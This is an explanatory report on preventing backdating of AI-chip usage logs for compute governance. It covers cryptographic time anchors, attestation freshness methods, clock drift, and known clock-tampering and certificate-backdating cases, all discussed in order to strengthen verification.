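# Preventing backdating of AI chip usage records with secure clocks and external time anchors

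## What is backdating of AI chip usage records, and who could do it?

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run large AI models. A usage record is a log that a chip keeps of how much work it did and when. Researchers have proposed these logs as a way for regulators, or states bound by a treaty, to check how a company or country uses its chips. Backdating means presenting an entry in the log as older than it is. Someone would do this for the same reason people backdate contracts and invoices, which is to avoid a rule that applies only to what happened after a certain date.

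Backdating is hard to prevent because the party with a motive to do it also has physical possession of the chip. The owner powers and cools the chip, administers its host computer and runs the network that connects it to everyone else. The verifier (a regulator, treaty partner or auditor) sees only the log, perhaps months later.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists six possible layers of verification, including logging by the chips themselves, devices attached to the chips, and human sources such as whistleblowers. It divides the verifier's job into checking that the uses an owner declares comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Dates matter to both checks, but most to the second. To rule out undeclared work at a data centre, a verifier has to account for every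 hour of every chip, which is impossible if the owner can change the recorded dates of the work.

### What a usage record would hold

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could record its own usage. Meters inside the chip would count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, data leaving the chip and use of the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in AI work. Counters that can only increase would preserve running totals if the power were cut. The chip would sign each measurement with its own secret key, so that a verifier could tell that chip's measurements from numbers somebody typed in.

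An invented entry (one signed statement in the log) might read: chip 0417, entry 5,212, 1.4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations since the last entry, 20 May, 14:00 to 15:00. The date and time are the only fields that depend on facts outside the chip. A meter can count operations because they happen inside the chip, but the chip can get the time only from a clock or a message, and the owner has some power over both.

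Chips on the market do not keep such a log. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) reported that even high-end GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 had no built-in sealed logging. The H100 has performance counters, but they are meant to help programmers find out why their code is slow, and users can reset them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a preprint from April 2026, gives the fullest assessment of readiness. It rates 20 proposed mechanisms on a four-step scale and places on-chip metering on the third step, "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Only "speculative" ranks lower. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and Ansari used the more cautious figure wherever sources disagreed, so they may slightly understate what chip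 firms have in their laboratories.

Ansari finds three designs for a meter in that literature. The first scatters thousands of security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors; 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. The second puts a separate supervising processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The third is the cheapest because it reuses the existing performance counters, but Ansari judges it the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. Counting from April 2026, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034. Proposals for the clock that would go with the meter are no further along.

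### The example of 1 June

Suppose that from 1 June every training run above a certain size needs a permit. (The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers above a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations.) An owner with no permit does a large run on 10 June, then shows the verifier a log in which the run is dated 20 May. Every count in the log is correct, but the false date makes the run look legal.

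If the verifier has the chip's complete log, the owner can only backdate the run to 20 May if the chip was free that day, because it cannot have done two full days' work in one. An owner who plans ahead can keep that day empty. Moving the run also leaves a gap in the log on 10 June, but chips break down, sit in storage and wait for jobs, so neither an idle day nor a gap proves backdating.

Forward-dating is the reverse of backdating, in which someone makes an entry in advance and presents it as made later. Suppose an owner has promised to keep a chip idle in a particular building through July. On 1 July the owner runs the chip's clock ahead, collects a month of entries showing an idle chip, sells the chip abroad and hands over the entries one day at a time. O'Gara and colleagues worry about a similar problem with operating licences, which an owner could stockpile and use all at once if the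 chip has no reliable clock to tell when they expire.

To rule out backdating, the owner has to show that an entry existed by the date it carries (a latest bound). Ruling out forward-dating requires showing that nobody could have made the entry before that date (an earliest bound).

An owner can also leave the entries alone and tamper with the clock, so that the chip works as designed but signs a wrong time. Slowing the clock is a clumsy way to do this. If a clock was right on 1 May and has to show 20 May on 10 June, it must count 19 days over 40 real days, which means running at less than half speed. If the chip runs at full speed throughout, its log will show 40 days of work in 19 days, more than twice what the hardware can do. The owner can avoid these impossible numbers by stopping the clock for 21 days while the chip is switched off. The clock is then three weeks behind, which can be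 detected only by comparing it with the true time.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

Most of the methods for tying a log to real time use the same few pieces of cryptography.

A **hash** is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who has only a file's hash can later check whether a file they are given is the original.

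A **digital signature** is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If an owner changes 1.4 to 1.2 in a signed entry, the check fails.

A **nonce** is a number used only once, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, say 739146, and the chip includes it in the reply it signs. A reply that the owner saved last week will not contain that number.

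In a **hash chain**, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Altering entry 40 changes its hash, which no longer matches the hash stored in entry 41, and updating entry 41 to match causes the same mismatch in entry 42. The newest hash, called the log head, therefore commits the owner to the whole history.

A **Merkle tree** does a similar job with hashes arranged in pairs. With four entries, the owner hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into a single root. To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the owner shows that entry along with the hash of the fourth and the joint hash of the first two, and the verifier recomputes the root. The proof grows slowly with the number of entries, taking 20 hashes for a tree of about a million.

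None of these contains a clock. A hash chain fixes the order of the entries, and a signature ties them to a key, but someone who has the key can build a chain of ten thousand entries in a few seconds and write any dates into it, and the signatures will still pass verification. Two documented frauds relied on this.

### Two cases of false dates under valid signatures

A certificate authority is a company whose signature browsers accept as proof that a website belongs to the party that claims it. From 1 January 2016, industry rules banned these companies from issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an older hash function that was no longer secure. Browsers had code to reject SHA-1 certificates whose validity started in 2016 or later. But the authority fills in the start date itself, and Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* explains that no cryptographic requirement ties that date to the day of signing.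 WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, kept issuing SHA-1 certificates in 2016 and dated them December 2015.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked this out from public archives of certificates. It found 62 dated Sunday 20 December 2015, spread over all 24 hours of the day. WoSign's staff appeared to issue certificates of this type by hand, since nearly all the others were dated within office hours on Chinese working days, with a dip at lunchtime. In July 2016, a researcher experimenting with an automated service of StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had quietly bought, got two SHA-1 certificates with the same December date. Somebody had apparently written that date into the software.

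All of that is circumstantial. There was firmer evidence for six of the certificates, which each contained a timestamp from Certificate Transparency, a public logging system. WoSign had needed these timestamps for Chrome to display the certificates as specially vetted. They were between 10 and 28 days later than the dates WoSign had written. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this kind with such timestamps, and no other gap exceeded 51 hours. Most were under three hours. Mozilla's *Incident S* explains that this amounts to proof because the timestamp is inside the certificate, so it must have existed before WoSign signed. One of the six also had a twin that used the newer SHA-256. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, the twin was dated 5 January, and the outside timestamps in the pair were 17 seconds apart.

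In three of the six, the outside timestamp fell just before 1 January, which proved that WoSign had backdated the certificates but not that it had broken the ban. In its September report, WoSign conceded that it had backdated the six certificates with timestamps and the two that the researcher had obtained. It blamed delays and a software bug for the six, and insisted that the other 54 really had been issued in 2015. Without the six timestamps, Mozilla would have had only a persuasive graph to set against WoSign's denial. WoSign did not admit to all 64 backdated certificates until October, when it said that some were intentional and others resulted from bugs that triggered the same process by mistake (Markham, *WoSign*, 2016). Google (2016) concluded that WoSign had knowingly evaded browser restrictions, and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from both companies (Mozilla, *Distrusting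 New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*).

The other case concerns Windows drivers, programs that run with nearly complete control of a computer. Starting with a 2016 version of Windows 10, Microsoft required new drivers to go through its own signing portal. To keep older drivers working, it made an exception for any driver whose signing certificate was issued before 29 July 2015 by an approved authority. *Old certificate new signature*, a 2023 report from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes how attackers used this exception to deploy thousands of malicious drivers. They signed the drivers with leaked private keys for old certificates, most of them long expired, and used freely available tools to give the signing program a false date from when the certificate was valid.

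Cisco Talos had much less evidence to work with than Mozilla. One tool left its author's alias and the name of a fake timestamping service in the signatures it produced, but a careful user could change both, and another tool left no trace. Comparing a driver's signing date with its compile date sometimes exposed the fraud, but an attacker can alter the compile date too. Windows showed a warning in the signature details of one re-signed driver but still loaded it. Microsoft responded by blocking the certificates entirely. The equivalent for chips would be to reject everything signed with a given chip's key, which would discard that chip's true entries along with the false ones.

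### Three levels of owner power

WoSign and the driver attackers both had the signing key. The owner of an AI chip may have that or may have a good deal less, and a method that stops a weak owner can be useless against a strong one. Three levels cover the range, each including the powers of the one before:

1. The owner controls the host software, the network and the power supply's on-off switch.
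2. The owner can interfere with the chip's physical surroundings or its clock source, for instance by changing the temperature or the supply voltage, or by replacing the part that supplies the clock's ticks.
3. The owner possesses the chip's signing key, or controls its firmware, the built-in software that would run the meters and the signing.

On today's GPUs, level 1 is enough to falsify usage records. Monfared and colleagues note that anybody with administrator rights on the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the on-device counters, so a log built on them would be only as trustworthy as the owner. Sealed meters would stop the owner from altering the counters directly, but the owner could still delay or block messages to and from the chip, hold entries back, and choose when to cut the power. Permanent memory is slow and wears out, so a fast-moving counter might save its value only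 once an hour, and a well-timed power cut could then erase most of an hour's work from the total. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a capacitor with enough charge to save the value one last time when the power fails.

Level 2 requires physical access to the hardware, but not necessarily opening the chip. O'Gara and colleagues want a clock that continuously corrects itself for temperature and pressure, and they suggest that a chip could wipe its own keys when its sensors detect something unusual. They present this as a research problem. Much of the existing work on tamper protection concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and must shed the heat through its protective enclosure. Even a low rate of false alarms could repeatedly interrupt the owner's legitimate work in a cluster of thousands of chips.

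An owner at level 3 can sign any entry with any date, and checking the signature won't reveal that the date is false. How hard it is to reach level 3 is disputed. On current hardware, the most likely basis for a sealed log is Nvidia's confidential computing, a set of features that shields work on the chip from the host's administrator and signs statements about the chip's state. Monfared and colleagues cite work in which researchers have already broken it in practice at low cost, and add that Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from what the feature is meant to resist.

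Ansari is less worried about this and sorts the threat by attacker. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in software and firmware. Well-funded groups could also measure a chip's power use to extract secrets, or disturb its voltage to corrupt a check. States have laboratories that can open a chip and probe or rewire it, but Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for them, to do that to thousands of chips one at a time. This argument is strong for backdating, because a training run on 5,000 chips leaves 5,000 logs and the false date has to appear in all of them. It fails when one attack works on every chip at once, for example through a firmware flaw or a backdoor inserted at the factory. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states.

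## What does it take to prove when a record was made?

A signature does not prove when an entry was made, so the proof has to come from events that the owner does not control. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain how to use such events in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. The maker of a document can prove that it was made after some moment by including a report of an event that nobody could have predicted, and before some moment by using the document to cause an event that other people observe.

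Bennett (2003), in *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication*, illustrates this with a kidnapper and an inventor. The kidnapper brings in information from the outside world by photographing a hostage with that day's newspaper, which shows that the photograph is no older than the newspaper. The inventor sends information out by mailing himself a description of the invention, and the postmark shows that the idea is at least that old.

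### Earliest and latest bounds

Including a beacon pulse, a random value that a public service publishes on a schedule, in a chip's log entry can show that the entry was made after a certain time. If nobody could have predicted the pulse before its release at time P, any entry containing it was made after P, so P is the entry's earliest bound.

A timestamp token is the equivalent of the postmark. The owner sends the entry's hash to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the current time T, signs the two together and returns the result. Nobody can create a new document to match an existing hash, so the entry must have existed by T. T is the entry's latest bound, and the span from P to T is its dating interval. An entry with a pulse from 14:59 and a token from 15:02 has a dating interval of three minutes.

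Both bounds require trust in outsiders but not in the chip. The earliest bound fails if somebody gave the owner the pulse in advance, and the latest bound fails if the authority signs a false time. An owner who has extracted the chip's signing key still cannot guess a pulse or get an honest authority to sign yesterday's date.

A timestamp token alone does not establish the earliest time a record could have been made. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, point out that somebody could create data and hold it for years before stamping it. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, concluded that if any time can pass between making a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against backdating. Their remedy was to make stamping part of creating the document. In their example, a telephone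 switch cannot process a call without linking information from the previous call.

Kavuri and colleagues describe how tokens can also give an earliest bound if the new data includes an old token. Nobody could have known the authority's signature before it signed, so the token works like a pulse. A chip could put last night's token into this morning's first entry and have tonight's log head stamped. But a single dishonest authority could then falsify both bounds.

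### How a hash chain spreads the bounds

A chip that writes an entry every hour does not need a pulse and a token for each one. In the invented log, the chip wrote entry 5,212 at 15:00 on 20 May. Suppose that this entry contains no pulse and that nobody stamped it. Entry 5,200, written at 03:00, contains a pulse from 02:59. At 23:02 the owner got a token for the log head, which was then the hash of entry 5,220.

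Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so entry 5,201 and every later entry must have been made after entry 5,200. Entry 5,212 was therefore made after 02:59. It must also have existed by 23:02, because the stamped hash depends on it.

Each entry thus inherits earliest bounds from the entries before it and latest bounds from the entries after it. Let P_j be the publication time of a pulse in entry j, and T_k the time on a token for the log head at entry k. The earliest bound of entry i is the largest P_j with j ≤ i, and its latest bound is the smallest T_k with k ≥ i.

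The chain fixes the order of the entries within a dating interval but not the time between them. Entries 5,200 to 5,220 share an interval of about 20 hours, and an owner with the signing key could have written all 21 in the last minute before the token. Haber and Stornetta noted the same limit in their scheme, which places a document only between the requests before and after it. Their scheme therefore works best when the gaps between requests are short compared with the precision needed. For a chip, adding pulses and tokens more often narrows the interval.

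Bounds can also pass from one log to another. Kavuri and colleagues built a system called Twine in which several parties include hashes of each other's records. Any path of hash links between two records proves which came first, even if the path runs through other parties' logs. One log in their network only collects hashes from the others and gets them timestamped. A data centre could similarly put the log heads of 10,000 chips into a Merkle tree and get one timestamp token for the root. Each chip would then need a proof of only 14 hashes to show that the token's latest bound applies to its own log.

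### Why a beacon pulse does not stop backdating

A pulse proves only that the entry containing it is no older than the pulse. This does not prevent backdating, because beacons keep public archives of old pulses for verifiers, and a backdater can copy a pulse from the date they want to claim. An entry written today can therefore contain last month's pulse. For this reason, Bennett used the beacon to prevent forward-dating and a public archive of hashes to establish the latest time an entry could have been written.

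*Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither protection implies the other. It studies the Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many participants in a network. In its scheme, each participant must do a slow computation in every period, using an input that includes a fresh pulse, and have the result logged by a common deadline. Without the pulse, one processor could do the work for any number of fake participants in advance, and without the deadline, it could spread the work over the whole period. If periods lasted an hour, removing a deadline set a few seconds after the pulse would let one processor support several hundred times as many fakes.

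They also tested the full scheme against five attacks, with five attempts at each. The pulse exposed attempts to prepare work early with a guessed value. The deadline stopped attackers from submitting work late or reusing a proof in the next period. The researchers have to assume that the log does not backdate the arrivals it records.

In the WoSign case, a value inside the certificates did expose their false dates, because a Certificate Transparency log issues each timestamp for one particular certificate, when it receives that certificate. In January, WoSign therefore had no December timestamp to copy. A beacon pulse, by contrast, is the same for everybody, so someone can copy an old one into a backdated entry.

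### The run of 10 June with a pulse, a token and both

In the permit example, the owner does a large run on 10 June and dates it 20 May because runs from 1 June onwards need a permit.

If the log contains only pulses, the owner can copy the 20 May pulse into the false entry. The verifier can conclude that the entry was made after 20 May, which is true but also consistent with the false date. This check would catch the owner only if they used a pulse from June by mistake.

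If the log has only tokens, the owner cannot get one for the entry before 10 June, when the entry is made. The token proves that the entry existed by 10 June. That does not contradict the false date of 20 May, since an honest owner could have made the entry then and waited three weeks to have it stamped.

With both, the dating interval runs from 20 May to 10 June. The permit rule took effect on 1 June, within that interval, so the evidence fits either a legal run or an illegal one. An owner who really did the work on 20 May and had the record stamped that evening would have an interval of a few hours, all before 1 June.

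Tokens therefore prevent backdating only if the rules treat a late or missing token as suspect. If the verifier accepted an owner's stated date without a timely token, a backdater could avoid requesting one. One strict rule would count every entry as made at the latest time the evidence allows. The run would count as work done on 10 June, and an entry with no token would count as made on the day the verifier received it.

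A more lenient rule would accept the date in an entry if a token followed within, say, 24 hours. This would allow backdating by up to a day, so an owner could do a run on the morning of 1 June and date it 31 May. The strict rule prevents this but misdates some honest owners' work, because a run that finished at 23:50 on 31 May and got its token at 00:05 would count as June work.

Network failures are harder to deal with. An honest owner whose connection fails from 30 May to 3 June has the same evidence as a cheat. The verifier can't accept the failure as an excuse, because the owner runs the network and could have caused it deliberately. Maleki and colleagues accept that an honest participant whose proof arrives late will drop out of their scheme for one period. The penalty for an unlicensed training run would presumably be much heavier, so the verifier would need a fairer way to handle failures.

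Forward-dating reverses the roles of pulse and token. Suppose an owner makes a month of idle entries on 1 July and sells the chip before 20 July. The owner can hold back each entry and have it stamped on the date it claims, so the tokens don't reveal that it was made early. Pulses prevent this because the chip cannot include the 20 July pulse in an entry made on 1 July, and the owner no longer has the chip when that pulse comes out.

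### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

Engineers face a similar problem in remote attestation, in which a device signs statements about its own state so that a distant party can decide whether to trust it. Relying on an old statement is risky because somebody may have tampered with the device since it was signed. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, compares three ways to show that a statement is fresh.

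With **timestamps**, the device signs the current time along with its statement. The verifier subtracts that time from its own and accepts the statement if the difference is below a threshold that allows for some disagreement between the clocks. However, the device's clock may not be secure. Many devices run their security code in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor sealed off from other software, but the IETF notes that the only clock is often outside it.

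With **nonces**, the verifier uses its own clock to record when it sent the random number and when the signed reply came back. The signature was made between those two times. Anyone who reads the log later has to trust the verifier's record of them. The IETF calls the resulting date "rough" because it applies to the signature, and the signed facts may be older. A device that can count elapsed time reliably can also report how old each reading was when it signed. If the verifier sends a nonce at noon, checks the reply two seconds later and sees a reported age of three hours, the reading is at most three hours and two seconds old.

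With **epoch identifiers**, a distributor regularly sends the same new value to all devices and verifiers. Devices include the newest value in their statements, and the verifier checks that it is among the recent ones. The verifier must keep a few old values because messages take time to arrive. If a new value comes out every 10 seconds and some deliveries take 30 seconds longer than others, the verifier needs about three old values as well as the current one.

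| Method | What the device needs | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | A trustworthy clock that agrees with the verifier's | A clock and a limit on acceptable age |
| Nonce | A connection when the verifier asks, but no clock | A clock and a record of each nonce awaiting a reply |
| Epoch identifier | A regular supply of new identifiers, but no clock | The same supply and a short list of recent identifiers |

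These methods can be combined. If a device has a tamper-proof clock set to the wrong time, one exchange with a nonce can establish how far off the clock is, and the device can use timestamps after that.

A beacon pulse is in effect a public epoch identifier, so it is also vulnerable to delay. The IETF warns that an attacker who delays identifiers can manipulate a device's estimate of the time, and that detecting lost or reordered messages does not prevent this. The owner of an AI chip needs only control of the network to do it. If the owner holds back every pulse after 20 May, a chip working as designed will write the 20 May pulse into its entries on 10 June. A verifier who received the entries live would notice the old pulse at once, but one who reads the log months later would not, unless an outside party had recorded when the entries arrived. That record would be a latest bound on when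 the entries were made.

*Epoch Markers*, an IETF draft by Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), defines data formats for epoch identifiers. One format reuses the contents of a timestamp token, but the hash in it is always that of the phrase "EPOCH_BELL". Including this marker in an entry establishes the earliest time the entry could have been made, but not the latest. The same format can establish a latest time when the hash comes from a log. Another format is a counter that only goes up. Its next value is easy to guess, so it establishes an earliest time only if the entry must also include the distributor's signature on that value.

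### What correct dates do not prove

An entry can be false even when the bounds on when it was made are narrow and correct. Suppose an owner who has the signing key expects to need an unlicensed run in June. On 20 May the owner writes an entry for a large run that never took place and has it stamped that evening. On 10 June the owner does the real run and logs the chip as idle. The log shows correctly when each entry was made, but the run looks legal.

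Bennett faced this problem with video evidence. A forger with fast enough software could create fake footage between receiving the pulse and sending out the hash. He proposed letting the beacon affect the scene as well as the recording, for example by projecting a pattern onto it or telling a person on camera when to touch their nose. Participants in Maleki and colleagues' scheme likewise compute on the pulse itself, so they cannot start before receiving it. A usage entry that lists a pulse beside a count of operations does not tie the pulse to the work. The chip could not have written the entry before the pulse was released, but it may have done the work earlier.

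The IETF makes a similar point about attestation, where a device may save a reading at startup and sign it only once it has a connection. In a usage log, each entry covers the work done since the previous one. If the meter works correctly, that work took place between the earliest time the previous entry could have been written and the latest time the current one could have been. With hourly entries and frequent anchors, this adds about an hour of uncertainty. But if a chip wrote nothing between 20 May and 10 June, a single entry would cover three weeks of work, and the verifier could not tell how much of it the chip did after 1 June.

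The bounds also do not show that the log is complete. Deleting an entry from the middle of a stamped log breaks the chain, but no token can reveal a chip that never kept a log or work that the meter did not count. An owner with the signing key could also equivocate, which means getting genuine tokens for two versions of a log on the same evening and later showing whichever one suits them.

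## How far can a clock on the chip be trusted when the owner controls its surroundings?

Entry 5,212 has a dating interval of about 20 hours. Within that interval, a verifier has only the chip's own clock to tell whether the chip wrote the entry at 15:00 or 22:00. How useful the clock is depends on how far wrong it could be, whether by accident or because the owner interfered with it.

### How a chip keeps time

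A digital clock consists of an oscillator, which produces a regular electrical signal, and a counter, which adds one for every cycle of the signal. Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on digital clocks, explain how software turns the count into a date. The counter normally starts when the power comes on, so the software divides the count by the oscillator's frequency to get seconds, and adds them to a starting time from outside:

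time = starting time + count ÷ frequency

At a million cycles a second, 3.6 billion cycles take one hour, so a chip that started counting at 14:00 would then give the time as 15:00.

A wrong starting time makes the clock wrong by a constant amount. If the counter stops, the clock falls behind by the length of the stop. If the oscillator runs at a different frequency from the one in the formula, the error grows for as long as the clock runs.

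The simplest oscillators are part of the chip itself. An RC oscillator repeatedly charges and discharges a capacitor through a resistor, and a ring oscillator sends a signal around a loop of logic gates. Temperature and supply voltage affect how fast current flows through these components, and so how fast the oscillator runs. The chipmaker STMicroelectronics calibrates its on-chip oscillators in the factory, but because of these effects it also provides a way to recalibrate them in use.

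A quartz oscillator is much steadier. It uses a sliver of crystal that vibrates at a frequency set mainly by its shape. Temperature and age still have small effects, the latter because the crystal's mounting relaxes and contaminants settle on its surface. The crystal isn't part of the silicon, so it is usually a separate component on the circuit board.

Engineers have several ways to improve on plain quartz. A temperature-compensated oscillator uses a thermometer and a circuit to correct its rate. An oven-controlled one keeps the crystal in a small heated chamber. A chip-scale atomic clock continually adjusts a quartz oscillator to match a frequency that a particular kind of atom absorbs. Nasrullah and Anwar list temperature-compensated quartz as the usual time source in data centres, and chip-scale atomic clocks in underwater surveillance networks.

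### How far a clock drifts when nobody interferes

The drift bound ρ is the largest fraction by which a clock's rate may differ from the true rate. Suppose a clock runs at 1 + r times the true rate, where r is between −ρ and ρ. After a real time d, it has counted d(1 + r), so it is wrong by r·d, at most ρ·d in either direction. Any error in the starting time adds to this.

Manufacturers usually give ρ, the bound on a clock's drift rate, in parts per million (ppm). A clock with a bound of 50 ppm can gain or lose 0.00005 × 86,400 = 4.3 seconds a day, or 26 minutes a year. With a bound of 1%, the error can reach 14.4 minutes a day.

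| Oscillator | Typical drift | Error after a day | Error after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip RC or ring | 1% | 14.4 minutes | 3.7 days |
| Plain quartz | 20 ppm | 1.7 seconds | 10.5 minutes |
| Temperature-compensated quartz | 2 ppm | 0.2 seconds | 1 minute |
| Oven-controlled quartz | 0.01 ppm | 0.9 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Chip-scale atomic clock | 0.001 ppm | 0.09 milliseconds | 0.03 seconds |

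The figure for plain quartz is a standard grade. *Calibration Methods for GreenCLKs*, a technical note from the chipmaker Renesas, refers to ±10 and ±20 ppm grades of the small crystals that ordinary electronic clocks use. The other rows give round figures for each type, and individual products can differ from them by a factor of ten.

Nasrullah and Anwar estimate much more drift, at several minutes a day for devices with cheap quartz and a few seconds a day for oven-controlled quartz. But three seconds a day is 35 ppm, worse than the ordinary crystals in Renesas's note, so their figures seem too loose to use as drift bounds.

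In the permit example, even an ordinary quartz clock would be accurate enough if the owner left it alone. A 20 ppm clock that was correct on 1 May would be off by at most 69 seconds on 10 June, while the owner needs it to be off by 21 days to backdate the record. A better oscillator does little to prevent backdating, because the manufacturer's drift bound applies only within a stated range of temperature and voltage and assumes that nobody has tampered with the clock.

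### How an owner can make the clock wrong

Heating or cooling the oscillator changes its rate without leaving a digital trace. Nasrullah and Anwar cite an experiment in which researchers aimed a laser at a quartz crystal and found that the crystal's frequency depended on the laser's power. They used this to extract cryptographic keys, but the same method would speed up or slow down a clock. Atomic clocks are also sensitive to temperature.

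An owner who changes the clock's temperature probably can't slow it enough to matter for backdating. Temperature normally shifts quartz by parts per million. If an owner could slow a crystal by 100 ppm, the clock would take 575 years to fall 21 days behind. An on-chip oscillator is easier to disturb, but even if the owner slowed it by 5%, falling 21 days behind would take 14 months.

Replacing the oscillator is more effective. If the chip gets its ticks from a crystal on the circuit board, an owner with physical access could remove the crystal and supply ticks at any rate the chip tolerates. If the owner slowed only the clock, the log would show more work than the chip could have done in the recorded time. But if the same crystal also sets the speed of the chip's computation, both slow down together and the log looks normal, though the owner loses computing time.

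An owner who controls only the host software (level 1) can sometimes get the same result by changing the numbers in the formula that converts cycles to time. Many processors lower their frequency to save energy. If a clock counts processor cycles and its software still divides by the old frequency, the clock runs slow. A counter slowed from 3 billion to 2 billion cycles a second would record an hour as 40 minutes. Nasrullah and Anwar point out that an attacker can control this error precisely without being detected. Recent Intel processors avoid the problem with a counter that runs at a fixed rate regardless of core speed.

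The counter's value can also be manipulated. Modern processors don't let the operating system overwrite the counter, but they have a separate register that adds an offset, so that several virtual machines on one computer can each have their own time. Whoever controls that register can move the clock forwards or backwards. Operating systems also have a standard command for correcting the clock from the network, which any program with enough privileges can use to set a false time. An outside attacker would first have to find a software flaw to gain those privileges, but the owner already has them.

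Lowering a processor's voltage at the right moment can corrupt the calculation of a new timestamp. The resulting errors are random, so this attack is better suited to making a clock useless than to making it show a chosen date.

The easiest way for an owner to put a clock three weeks behind is to cut the power for three weeks, provided that the clock has no other supply. This takes no skill and works on a whole data centre at once. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) gives top priority to stopping attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. By that standard, cutting the power and tampering with the host software are greater threats to a clock than laser attacks.

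### The clock in a Trusted Platform Module

Many computers already contain a clock that can sign its readings. It is part of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and vouches for the state of the machine. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock*, part of the manual for a set of TPM programs, lists what the current version, TPM 2.0, reports:

- Time: the milliseconds since the TPM last powered on.
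- Clock: the milliseconds for which the TPM has had power since somebody last cleared it.
- Reset count: the number of resets since it was last cleared.
- Restart count: the number of lesser interruptions, such as a shutdown command, since the last reset.

The TPM also reports a "safe" flag, which shows whether its clock may have resumed from a slightly earlier value than one it has already reported. This can happen after a sudden power cut because the TPM copies its clock to permanent memory only at intervals.

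None of these values is a date, so somebody has to record what the clock read at a known time. After that, the clock counts time only while it has power. If the owner unplugs the machine for 21 days, the clock falls 21 days behind and the reset count goes up by one. A verifier could tell that there had been an interruption, but not how long it lasted.

The owner can also set the clock. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014), the specification from the industry group that designed the TPM, includes reference code that rejects any new clock value lower than the current one. Moving the clock forward lets an honest owner correct it after a shutdown, but it also helps a dishonest owner create July's idle entries in advance, on 1 July.

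Another command, documented in tpm2-tools as *tpm2_clockrateadjust*, speeds up or slows down the clock so that it better matches real time. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) notes that an attacker who owns the TPM can use its settings to make the clock drift by as much as 32.5%. At that rate, the clock could lose 7.8 hours a day and fall 21 days behind in 65 days. The TPM's designers assumed that the owner would want the right time, which is not a safe assumption for usage records.

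### Trusted time in Intel and AMD processors

Intel's SGX is a trusted execution environment that runs each protected program in an isolated area called an enclave. It is a useful test case for AI chips because the enclave has to get the time on a computer whose administrator may be hostile.

Intel provided a "trusted time" function for SGX enclaves until it withdrew the function in 2020. Even before then, according to Nasrullah and Anwar, a compromised operating system could undermine the function by delaying its responses. A newer version of SGX lets the enclave read the processor's counter directly. The operating system cannot alter the counter while the enclave is running, but it can interrupt the enclave at any time, and the host can change the counter before the enclave resumes.

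A 2023 system called T3E takes the time from the computer's TPM. Getting a verified timestamp from a TPM takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so the enclave uses each one several times. After a set number of uses, it halts until a new timestamp arrives. If the operating system delays the timestamps, the program slows down, and its customer is supposed to notice. But Bettinger and colleagues explain that the limit is hard to set because the right number of uses depends on the program, its workload and the hardware. T3E also relies on a clock whose rate can be adjusted, since it uses the TPM's. The system works even less well for a usage log, because only the owner who caused the slowdown would be in a position to notice it.

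In *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023), several enclaves keep time together. Each enclave checks its processor's counter against the number of simple instructions it can run in the same period. After an interruption, it stops relying on its own time and asks the other enclaves for the time, or a trusted time server if none of them can answer. The paper claims that the error in Triad's timestamps is bounded even if the company running the hardware is hostile.

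The system's designers did not publish any tests under attack. Bettinger and colleagues could not get the original code, so they built their own version and attacked the way each enclave measures its counter's speed. The enclave asks the server to answer some messages immediately and others after one second, then uses the difference to calculate the number of ticks in a second. In the experiment, one attacked machine delayed the one-second answers by 100 milliseconds. The enclave counted 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks but treated them as one second's worth, so it overestimated the frequency by 10%. Its clock therefore lost 91 milliseconds every second, or about 2.2 hours a day.

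Delaying the immediate answers instead made the clock gain 113 milliseconds a second. The error also spread to the two honest enclaves, because an enclave in Triad adopts another enclave's time if that time is later than its own. The slow clock did not spread, but the attacker could keep it slow by interrupting the enclave less often, since an enclave requests the time only after an interruption.

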